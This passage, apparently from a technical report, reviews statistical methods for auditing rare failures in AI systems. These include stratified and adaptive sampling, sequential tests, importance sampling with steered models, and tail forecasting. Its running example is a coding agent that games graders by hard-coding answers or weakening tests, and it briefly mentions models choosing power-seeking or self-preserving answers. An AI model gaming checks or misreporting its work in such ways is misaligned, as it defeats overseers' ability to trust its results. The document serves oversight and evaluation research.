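Neyman allocation depends on how much the verdicts vary within each stratum. An auditor with no past audits can estimate this from a pilot, a first batch of reviews whose results decide how to divide the rest. Suppose the coding agent's auditor starts with 300 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs. About 12 of the flagged outputs are gamed. In 94% of audits, none of the unflagged outputs are, so their verdicts are identical and their estimated variance is zero. The formula then assigns all 2,400 remaining reviews to flagged outputs.

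The estimate for unflagged outputs then stays at zero. If their gaming rate were 0.1% instead of 0.02%, the pilot would still find no gaming among them 74% of the time, and the auditor would report an overall rate near 0.08% when the true rate was 0.18%. A bigger pilot wouldn't solve this, because at the 0.02% rate, a 95% chance of finding at least one unflagged case takes about 15,000 reviews.

Reallocation also biases the estimate. In the 6% of audits where the pilot finds an unflagged case, the formula assigns the remaining reviews to unflagged outputs, which lowers the observed gaming rate among those outputs from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 1,800. If the auditor pools the pilot with the later reviews, the estimated gaming rate averages 0.083%, a sixth below the true 0.0996%.

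Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this bias by computing one estimate from the pilot and another from the later reviews, then averaging them with weights fixed in advance. The result is unbiased as long as every stratum gets at least one later review, but one is far too few when gaming is rare. With equal weights, if the only later review in the unflagged stratum happened to find gaming, the estimated rate would rise by 49 percentage points.

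The auditor can avoid giving the unflagged stratum too few reviews by adding pseudo-counts, which are imaginary verdicts used to set the allocation but not to calculate the estimate. Suppose the pilot finds no gaming among unflagged outputs. Adding half a gamed and half an honest output to each stratum raises the unflagged rate used for allocation from zero to about 0.17%, and all 2,400 remaining reviews go to unflagged outputs. That is more than the ideal share, but the standard error is 0.035 percentage points, close to the best possible 0.032. A minimum quota is simpler. Reserving 1,500 reviews for unflagged outputs, regardless of the pilot results, keeps the upper bound after a clean audit at or below 0.2%.

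Shen, Li and colleagues measured the effect of the trap on ordinary benchmarks, using 107 combinations of model and benchmark. They treated each task as a stratum and each run of the model as a review. Allocating runs by the raw pilot results cut the variance by only 5.7% to 8.5% compared with equal runs per task, even with the best pilot size chosen in hindsight. A task whose pilot runs all passed or all failed seemed to have no variance and typically got only one more run. A Bayesian model that pooled information across tasks cut the variance by 12.8% with 8 runs per task and 33.6% with 64. Perfect knowledge of the tasks would have cut it by about 60%.

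### Thompson sampling

TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, reconsiders the allocation after every review:

1. Review at least two outputs from each stratum.
2. For each stratum, combine the verdicts so far with a prior to get a distribution of plausible variances, and draw one value σ² from it at random.
3. Calculate N²σ²/(n(n + 1)) for each stratum, where N is its size and n is its number of reviews. This is proportional to how much one more review there would reduce the variance of the overall estimate.
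4. Review one output from the stratum with the largest value, update its distribution, and return to step 2.

If the variances were known, always picking the largest value would give the best allocation at every budget. Because they are unknown, the method uses random draws (Thompson sampling). A stratum with few reviews has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another review. A greedy rule that uses the current estimate instead of a draw may never return to a stratum that looked uniform at first.

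Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%. TS-Neyman's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal allocation's. Equal allocation had a mean squared error 36% to 49% higher than the ideal. A pilot with a single reallocation had up to 38 times the ideal mean squared error, and the greedy rule had up to 79 times.

They then estimated how often a text classifier misjudged online comments, grouping the comments into strata by the classifier's confidence. The greedy rule's error was 1.8 times the ideal with 100 labels and 34 times the ideal with 2,000. The gap presumably grew because the rule kept assigning extra labels to the wrong strata. TS-Neyman's error stayed within about 8% of the ideal.

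Even the rarest errors in those tests were about a hundred times as common as unflagged gaming. With the coding agent, the prior would largely determine how reviews are split. A prior worth two observations with a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no verdict, acts much like adding half an imaginary gamed output to the data. If no unflagged review finds gaming, TS-Neyman ends with about 2,350 unflagged reviews and 650 flagged ones, almost exactly the ideal split. The close match is partly luck, but a prior a quarter as strong would still give unflagged outputs about 2,000 reviews. Morikawa and colleagues recommend combining their method with minimum quotas, since a stratum that matters little to the average may still matter for safety.

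### Active testing and LURE

Active testing selects individual outputs instead of sampling from strata, usually with a second model that predicts which outputs will be bad and is updated after each verdict. The plain average of the verdicts is then biased, like an unweighted average across strata. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by weighting the verdicts with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021).

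Suppose the auditor reviews M of N outputs without repeats, and the m-th pick had probability q of landing on the output it did. That output's weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

and the estimated gaming rate is the average of weight × verdict, with 1 for gamed and 0 for honest. The product (N − m + 1)q compares the output's chance of selection with its chance under a random pick from the outputs still left. It equals 1 if every pick is random, and so does the weight. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks all the corrections towards zero as the reviews approach the whole log, where the plain average is exactly right.

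With 3,000 reviews from a million outputs, that factor is at least 0.997, so a LURE weight is almost the same as the ordinary importance-sampling weight. With LURE, however, the auditor can change the sampling probabilities after every verdict and the estimate stays unbiased. As *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a random sample also gives an unbiased estimate, so active testing is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance.

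According to *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the ideal sampling probabilities are proportional to each item's loss, which here would mean picking only gamed outputs. Replacing the loss with the monitor's probability that an output is gamed gives exactly the same variance as a random sample, even if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Sampling in proportion to their square roots, as in Marchant and Rubinstein's rule, gives a lower variance.

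Poor early sampling probabilities also have a lasting effect, because LURE cannot revise old weights when the probabilities improve (*Active Surrogate Estimators*, 2022). For example, an unflagged case of gaming found while only 5% of draws are uniform still adds 0.67 percentage points to the final estimate, even if all later draws are uniform.

LURE also requires the auditor to pick at random and record every q, which an auditor who follows hunches cannot do. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, conclude that an audit guided by hunches cannot estimate average performance. It can still test whether the system has a failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which the system performs below a threshold.

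### Which prompts to run again

After running every test prompt a few times, an auditor may have budget to rerun only some of the prompts that have not failed. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether the failures already seen can guide that choice. They ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two small models, then trained a classifier to predict failures from the prompts' wording and meaning. They used the classifier to rank the prompts that had not failed, and ran all the prompts 150 times to see which of those would fail.

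For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16.0% of the prompts with no early failure had a later one. In the top tenth of the ranking, 40.8% did, which is 2.54 times the overall rate. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rates were 3.8% overall and 7.1% in the top tenth, a ratio of 1.87. Picking prompts similar to those that had already failed did nearly as well, with ratios of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. An auditor who has found one gamed task can therefore start with the tasks most similar to it.

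Some of these hidden failures may be mistakes by the automatic judge. In a check of 200 responses, about a fifth of its flags were wrong. With 150 responses per prompt, even a judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 1,000 would make 14% of completely safe prompts look like hidden failures. The ranking placed at least three quarters of the hidden failures outside its top tenth, so finding no failures in that tenth is weak evidence about the remaining prompts.

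The rate of unsafe responses barely changed between 5 and 150 runs, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen. The extra runs helped find which prompts fail but added almost nothing to the estimate of the overall rate.

### Stopping at a find

If an auditor reviews random outputs one at a time, stops at the first gamed one, and estimates the rate as 1/n, where n is the number reviewed, the estimate will be too high on average. For a true rate of p, its average is −p ln(p)/(1 − p). When the true rate is 0.1%, that is 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate. Nearly a tenth of such audits end within 100 reviews, giving estimates of 1% or more. Long audits can't offset these overestimates, because no estimate can fall below zero.

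J. B. S. Haldane published a remedy in 1945. The auditor chooses a number k of at least 2 in advance, reviews until the k-th gamed output, and reports

(k − 1)/(n − 1).

The last review is always a find, so counting it would overstate the rate. Leaving it out makes the estimate exactly unbiased.

The drawback is an unpredictable workload. With k = 3 and a rate of 0.1%, the audit takes 3,000 reviews on average, but 42% of audits take more. An auditor who can't go past 3,000 can stop there and report the number found divided by 3,000. The estimate is still unbiased under this combined rule. Whether the audit ends at the third case or at the 3,000-review limit, the estimate equals the probability, given the final counts, that the first review found gaming, and that probability averages out to the true rate.

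Stopping at a fixed number of finds also makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Without a cap, stopping at k = 3 finds gives a standard error about as large as the rate, compared with 58% of the rate for a fixed sample of 3,000. Stopping at k = 10 lowers the standard error to about 35% of the rate but takes 10,000 reviews on average.

### Extending an audit that has failed

The stopping rule also affects whether an agent passes. Extending a 2,995-review audit to 4,742 reviews after one find raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% for an agent whose gaming rate equals the tolerable rate. Extending it again to 6,294 reviews after a second find raises that chance to 9.4%.

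*CORE-RL* recommends starting with a small test and adding episodes only while a pass remains feasible. To pass a policy at a failure limit of 5% with 90% confidence, it requires 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. Someone who tried these three sizes in turn, without correcting for the repeated checks, would pass a policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% in 17.6% of cases instead of 10%.

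Checking more often makes the problem worse. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) test whether a model update changes too many decisions outside its intended area. In their simulation, recomputing the exact upper bound every five samples wrongly passed 33% of updates that were exactly at a 2% limit.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that a rule that can pass an agent even after finding some gaming must be calibrated separately. This is easy if the rule allows only one extension. The auditor passes the agent if the first 3,688 reviews are all clean. If exactly one of them was gamed, the auditor extends the audit to 4,992 reviews and passes the agent if all the additional reviews are clean. An agent with a gaming rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 5% overall chance of passing. With the option to extend, passing without an extension takes 693 more clean reviews than the ordinary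 audit requires.

The same problem arises when an operator retrains a failed agent and audits it again. If every version is still at the tolerable rate, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 23%. For a series of updates, Usama and Qadir allow the t-th audit an error of 6/(π²t²) times the total, so the errors never add up to more than the total, however many audits there are. With a total error of 5%, the first audit requires 3,492 clean reviews and the second 4,878.

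### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Methods that remain valid under continuous checking are easiest to understand as bets. The auditor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next output will be honest, at odds that would be fair if the agent gamed exactly 1 output in 1,000. If the true rate is that high or higher, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore pass the agent as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that games this often.

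If the auditor bets all the money each time, every honest output multiplies it by 1/0.999, and it reaches $20 after 2,995 honest outputs in a row. A single gamed output loses all of it, so this strategy is equivalent to the ordinary audit that requires a sample with no gaming.

In Abraham Wald's sequential test, from 1945, the auditor chooses a rate of gaming that a good agent might have, such as 1 in 10,000, to compare with the rate being tested, 1 in 1,000. After each review, the auditor multiplies the money by the verdict's probability at the lower rate divided by its probability at the higher one. The multiplier is 0.9999/0.999 for an honest output and 0.1 for a gamed one, which is the same as staking nine tenths of the money on each review and keeping one tenth in reserve. An agent with no gamed outputs in the sample passes after 3,327 reviews, 332 more than in the fixed audit, and each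 gamed output found adds about 2,560 reviews.

Wald's test can also fail an agent when the likelihood ratio in favor of the good rate falls too low. Suppose the auditor sets the good rate at 1 in 2,000 and fails the agent if the ratio falls to 0.25. An agent at the good rate then passes 81% of the time, and its audit takes about 13,800 reviews on average, compared with 19,439 for a fixed-size audit with similar power. But the length varies greatly, and the test has no upper limit unless the auditor sets one.

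The auditor may not know which gaming rate below the limit to name. Usama and Qadir spread the test's weight across ten guesses, with half on a rate of zero. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, an update passes after about 3,460 reviews if none of them finds gaming. This test wrongly passed 3.3% of updates in the simulation where repeatedly checking the ordinary bound wrongly passed 33%.

To build a confidence sequence, the auditor makes such bets against every possible rate at once. After each review, the upper bound is the highest rate against which the auditor has not yet reached $20. All the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the auditor can stop at any moment, for any reason, and doesn't need to name a tolerable rate beforehand. *RiLACS* (2021) uses confidence sequences to check election results, where the count of sampled ballots ends as soon as the sequence supports the announced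 outcome.

That freedom can be expensive. The table gives the reviews needed to show that the gaming rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Method | No gamed outputs found | One gamed output found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit allowing none | 2,995 | Fails |
| One planned extension | 3,688 | 4,992 |
| Wald's test, good rate 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 5,885 |
| Ten guesses (Usama and Qadir) | about 3,460 | about 7,700 |
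| Confidence sequence, Beta(1, 999) | about 4,740 | about 7,200 |
| Confidence sequence, uniform | about 12,400 | about 15,400 |

The last two rows differ only in how the auditor spreads the initial money over possible rates. The uniform version wastes most of it on rates of tens of percent. A badly chosen spread makes the audit longer but, unlike a badly chosen prior in a Bayesian bound, can't make the confidence sequence invalid. An outsider therefore has little reason to object to an informed choice, provided the auditor made it before the first review.

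Some confidence sequences need so many reviews that they are impractical for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 but does not use the low variance of rare events. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence with this sequence would take about 3.4 million clean reviews.

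No method reaches a clean pass with fewer reviews than the fixed audit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves a minimum for every valid procedure, adaptive or not, and in the simplest case it equals the fixed audit's 2,995. Sequential methods save reviews when a few gamed outputs turn up, or when the result is obvious early. Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent exploits one particular grader. Following the approach of Zhou and colleagues, the auditor bets against the claim that the agent games at most 10% of that grader's tasks. If the auditor names 50% as the alternative, each gamed output multiplies the auditor's money by five, so two in a row are enough to reject the claim.

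All of this assumes the auditor reviews outputs in random order. An auditor who works through the month's outputs by date and stops early has audited only the first part of the month.

### Risk-limiting financial audits

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines unequal sampling with the freedom to stop early. An auditor wants to estimate the share of a company's reported money that is misstated, and has an AI system's guess for each transaction. The auditor draws transactions with probability proportional to their value, weights each result to correct for the unequal probabilities, and builds a confidence sequence by betting against every possible misstated share. The audit ends when the confidence sequence is narrow enough.

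They also use a bound that holds with certainty. The unreviewed transactions can't contain more misstatement than their total value, so reviewing a few large ones can remove much of the uncertainty about the total misstatement. In simulations with a target width of five percentage points, sampling all transactions with equal probability and without this bound required reviewing every transaction, while sampling by value required far fewer reviews.

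An operator could replace the transaction's value with the potential damage from each output, and would then estimate the share of potential damage exposed to gaming rather than the share of outputs gamed. This makes sense if a small fraction of outputs involves payments or security.

The AI guesses are harder to carry over because Shekhar and colleagues use them to choose samples only if each guess is within a known percentage of the truth. Suspicion scores can't meet that condition, since most outputs with a positive score are honest and have a true value of zero. For guesses of unknown quality, the method samples by value alone and uses the guesses to adjust the estimate, weighting them based on past reviews. In the simulations, this adjustment saved many reviews when the guesses closely tracked the truth, but few otherwise.

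Oversampling flagged outputs still increases the number of reviews needed when an audit finds no gaming. If half of the draws go to flagged outputs, ruling out a gaming rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,990 clean reviews, even if the auditor bets everything on each review being clean.

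## Importance sampling when generating new outputs

If a trick occurs once in ten million of an agent's outputs, a month's log of one million outputs will probably not contain it, and no weighting of the log can then reveal it. An auditor who can run the model can instead alter it so that it games far more often, collect the gamed outputs, and weight each one to correct for the change.

For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. After n outputs from the altered model, the estimated gaming rate is

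(1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the gamed outputs).

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so p(x) is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. The auditor computes p(x) and q(x) by running both models over the finished text. As with logged outputs, the estimate is unbiased because the q's cancel, provided the altered model can write every gamed output that the original can.

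Suppose the original model games a task in 1 run out of 10,000 and the altered model in 1 out of 5, and every gamed output is exactly 2,000 times as likely under the altered model. Each gamed output then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 runs of the altered model, the auditor sees about 100 gamed outputs, and the standard error is about 9% of the original model's gaming rate. Sampling directly from the original model would take 1.25 million runs to reach the same precision, and 500 direct runs would contain no gaming 95% of the time.

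Real alterations raise the probability of some gamed outputs much more than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show what this costs. Let r be the share of altered runs that are gamed, and d the variance of the weights among those runs divided by the square of their average. The variance of the estimate, as a fraction of the squared true rate, is

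(1 − r + d) / (r × n).

In the example, d is zero and the saving over direct sampling is 2,500-fold. If d were 99, the saving would be 20-fold, and the 100 gamed runs would give the auditor about as much information as a single case found in 10,000 direct runs.

### Estimates from an altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test on harmful replies. It first shows that one reply per prompt reveals little. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, a judge model rated 1.6% of the replies harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one reply rated harmful. Some of that rise could come from the judge's false positives, as with Broadwater and Broadwater's hidden failures.

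The altered model is the original with a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which makes the behaviour more likely without retraining. An auditor can adjust the strength of this vector. To keep the altered model close to the original, the auditor can also switch to the original after a set number of tokens, so that each later token multiplies the weight by exactly 1. Another option is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token, with a share α from the original.

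Mixing by token limits each token's ratio to 1/α, but these limits multiply across the reply. With α = 1/2, the weight of a 100-token reply could in principle reach 2^100, or about 10^30. A stronger safeguard is to pick one of the two models at random to write each whole reply. If the original model writes a share λ of the replies, no weight can exceed 1/λ, as with Hesterberg's defensive mixture.

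The ideal altered model would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original produces them. Every weight would then equal the true rate, and the estimate would have no variance. Nobody can sample from this ideal without already knowing which replies are harmful, so Angell and colleagues looked for the closest available match with the cross-entropy method:

1. Generate replies with a random assortment of settings.
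2. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the assortment.
3. For each candidate setting, calculate the weighted sum of the log-probabilities that it gives to those harmful replies.
4. Choose the setting with the highest sum.

Step 3 needs no new replies, because a model can score existing text. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used the same settings for every request. In their tests, this choice had a lower error than the other push strengths they tried.

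Importance sampling reportedly matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and estimated rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The evidence at that rate is weak because the reference sample was 10,000 direct replies per request, which would contain one harmful reply on average. With one harmful reply, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful reply in the reference sample. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this would exclude about 37% of requests. The remaining reference estimates would average 1.6 per 10,000, so even a perfect method would seem to underestimate. The evidence is better at rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, where the reference sample would contain ten or more harmful replies on average.

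The same approach worked on harmless prompts that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, though it was tested on only 20 prompts for each behaviour. It was never less accurate than direct sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

Rewording a request could change how often it drew harmful replies by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. One request had an estimated rate below 1 in a million for the model Phi-4, but its riskiest rewording had a rate of 19%. Direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 replies per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the riskiest one. A precise gaming rate for one wording of a coding task may therefore be a poor guide to the rate when users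 phrase the task their own way.

They also used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, with good results. But a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the test doesn't show that the prediction works for new requests.

### Rarer events and longer outputs

Building an altered model in this way requires examples of the behaviour, which an auditor looking for gaming at a rate of 1 in a million may not have. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model towards a signal that is available before anyone has found a case. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the method strengthens the penalty whenever the observed weights become too uneven.

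They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in a short output, up to 50 tokens long for GPT-2 Small. They chose this event because its true rate can be calculated accurately. At each step, the model gives a probability that the token comes next, so every run contributes information even if the token never appears. For token events with rates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, the method used over 800 times less computation than direct sampling on average, including the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, about 95% of estimates for a typical event in this range were within a factor of 16 of the true rate.

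When the rare event is a token, the training signal is the token's probability. Gaming has no such obvious signal, but Yang and colleagues argue that a signal for a step the event requires can be enough, such as a delete command when the event is the destruction of data. A signal that is too broad only wastes runs, but one that misses some forms of the event can ruin the estimate. For example, an auditor of a coding agent might train the sampling model to edit test files more often. Some runs would be wasted on honest edits, but an agent can also game by hard-coding an answer without touching the tests. The training could make hard-coding rarer than before, so most audits would miss it and the few that found it would give it an enormous weight.

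As with logged outputs, the observed weights can't reveal this problem. The penalty doesn't solve it either. It limits how far the model concentrates on the gaming it has found, but it can't recover kinds of gaming that the signal doesn't detect.

Weights become much more uneven as outputs get longer, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% at each token, independently of the other tokens. The table shows how many altered runs would then give as much information as one run with equal weights.

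| Tokens written by the altered model | Runs needed for one effective run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^43 |

A coding session can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The auditor could keep the importance weights from exploding by altering the model only for a short stretch where a decision to game seems likely, such as just after a test fails, and letting the original model generate the rest. Gaming that starts anywhere else would be about as hard to find as in a direct sample.

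### Splitting promising partial outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) changes how many times the model continues each partial output, without changing the model itself. The technique comes from molecular simulation. Suppose 100 partial outputs each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might lead to gaming. The auditor makes 50 copies from those two and divides their combined weight of 0.02 equally, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. The auditor also keeps 50 drawn from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. The model then continues all 100, and the process repeats at later checkpoints. If five of the 50 suspicious copies end in gaming and nothing else does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

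This resembles stratified sampling repeated during generation. The estimate is unbiased however the auditor groups the partial outputs, because each group keeps its total weight. Poor grouping can still increase the variance severely.

On one story prompt, the 33-million-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used wrote a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, their best version, which grouped partial stories by the model's internal state early on and by a toxicity score later, was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient.

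They also ran the altered-model method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt. About 45% of its samples were toxic, but its estimates varied so much that it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. This shows that an altered model can produce thousands of toxic outputs and still give a worse estimate than a direct sample that usually contains none. However, a test on one prompt by the developers of a rival method is not enough reason to dismiss the altered-model method.

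Another of their tests widens the definition of the target after the samples have been collected, a problem auditors are likely to have. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate on a second prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and recalculated every estimate from the existing samples. The estimates from Angell's method and another that steers generation towards the target were 58% and 61% too low. Those from the weighted ensembles that used the model's internal state were within about 2% of the true rate. An auditor who tunes an altered model to hard-code answers, and later decides that weakening tests also counts as gaming, should expect a similar underestimate and generate new outputs.

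### Searching for prompts that fail

Rare failures can also come from rare inputs. Much of this research began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). According to Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), that paper formalised the problem for a model that always writes its most likely next token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model write a particular token, at rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The reference rates came from running 4.3 billion random inputs through models with one, two or four layers.

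Two of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that produce the token and weight them by their original probability. For the rarest tokens they often find none, so the estimate is zero. A third method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n activations into n² combinations. The parts are not independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates the token's probability, most of all for the rarest tokens.

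Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of 1 in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to estimate. At each stage, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the token, then copies the rest and varies the copies. It draws the variations from a fitted approximation to the model's real activations, so errors in the fit carry over to the estimate. In their tests, it was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token.

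Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied the cross-entropy method to inputs. Their search needs only prompts and verdicts, not access to the model's internals. They varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The model answered each version several times, and a failure meant that the majority answer was wrong. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem template, the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures.

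The search starts with random versions and shifts towards the names and numbers in those that fail. After ten rounds, the researchers mix the learned sampling distribution with 10% to 50% uniform draws to limit the weights. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per answer, where the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. With four votes on the same template, it saved almost no runs. Voting helps because it removes random slips and leaves the errors that a particular input causes nearly every time. Across all the reported combinations with 10% uniform draws, the median saving was about 2.8-fold.

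Gaming by coding agents might be concentrated too, since Thaman removed most exploits with simple changes to the test environments. But the search, like a pilot sample, has to turn up some failures before they can guide later draws. The smallest version that Kim and colleagues tried used 500 draws in each of ten rounds, for a total of 5,000, which is more than the 3,000 reviews in the running example. The method is practical for an audit only if an automatic check can supply most of the verdicts.

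### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than anyone can test. For each sampled prompt they measure p, the probability that a reply shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

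ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b,

in which a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives Q, the probability they forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Under this relation, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts leads to gaming once in a million runs, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10,000. If Q is the riskiest prompt's gaming rate, −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives a rate of 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. Small errors grow as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the rate at 1,000 prompts were 1 in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.6%.

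Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts that ask for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 prompts per topic. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without writing any replies. When they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. In their introduction, they report a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

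The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% above describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Fitting only the tail still worked better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The bell-curve fit had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

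In a smaller test, closer to what an auditor would do, the researchers drew 100 or more replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or about 1.5-fold, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often models choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those errors were also small, but the researchers warn that such answers may not match behaviour in open-ended work.

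The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest of many values follows one of three types of distribution in fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, by a loose analogy with the regular way models improve with more training. They suggest testing the fit for each forecast as future work.

Coding tasks could easily break the assumption. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 has a broken grader that the agent exploits every time, and the agent almost never games the other tasks. A sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no broken grader, in which case its ten highest scores show only how the ordinary tasks vary. A month of a million tasks would have about 100 broken graders, which the fitted line would not predict. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same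 population as the tested ones, which fails if users adapt their prompts to exploit the model.

Measurement noise can create a tail where none exists. If 1,000 prompts all have a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and the auditor runs each one 100 times, about five will show a rate of 2% or more by chance. These would be among the ten that determine the fit. The auditor should therefore rerun the highest-scoring prompts and use only the new runs to estimate their rates. The altered-model method could help, since it aims to measure small rates for single prompts.

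### Scoring estimates of rare rates

Comparing these methods requires a penalty for wrong estimates, and the choice of penalty can change which method ranks best. The most familiar choice is the squared error relative to the true rate. Yang and colleagues point out that it can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates, since the penalty for an underestimate is never more than 1, while the penalty for an estimate ten times too high is 81. A method that always reported zero would receive a penalty of 1 on every event, and could rank above a method whose estimates are usually close but occasionally much too high.

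| Estimate | Relative squared error | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1/100 of the true rate | 0.98 | 4 | 94 |
| 1/10 of the true rate | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 times the true rate | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times the true rate | 9,801 | 4 | 3.6 |

Squared error in powers of ten penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but someone who is unsure of the rate minimizes their expected penalty by reporting a rate that is too low. If a rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the report with the lowest expected penalty is 1 in 10,000. The average of the two rates is about 1 in 2,000, so an operator who relied on the reported rate would expect only a fifth as many gamed outputs as the evidence implies. A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if reporting the honest average minimizes the expected penalty.

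The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is a proper scoring rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. However, a single estimate of zero makes the total loss infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true rates, which no auditor would have. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of proper scoring rules that stay finite at zero and have a parameter that sets how much more heavily they penalize underestimates than overestimates.

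The ranking of methods changed with that setting. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An operator whose main worry is undetected gaming could reasonably prefer the recombination method, but should choose the penalty before comparing any results.

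This choice matters especially for importance sampling, because its estimates can be right on average yet too low in nearly every audit. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat each estimate many times and report the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of the repetitions do not exceed.

### Carrying the methods over to long-running agents

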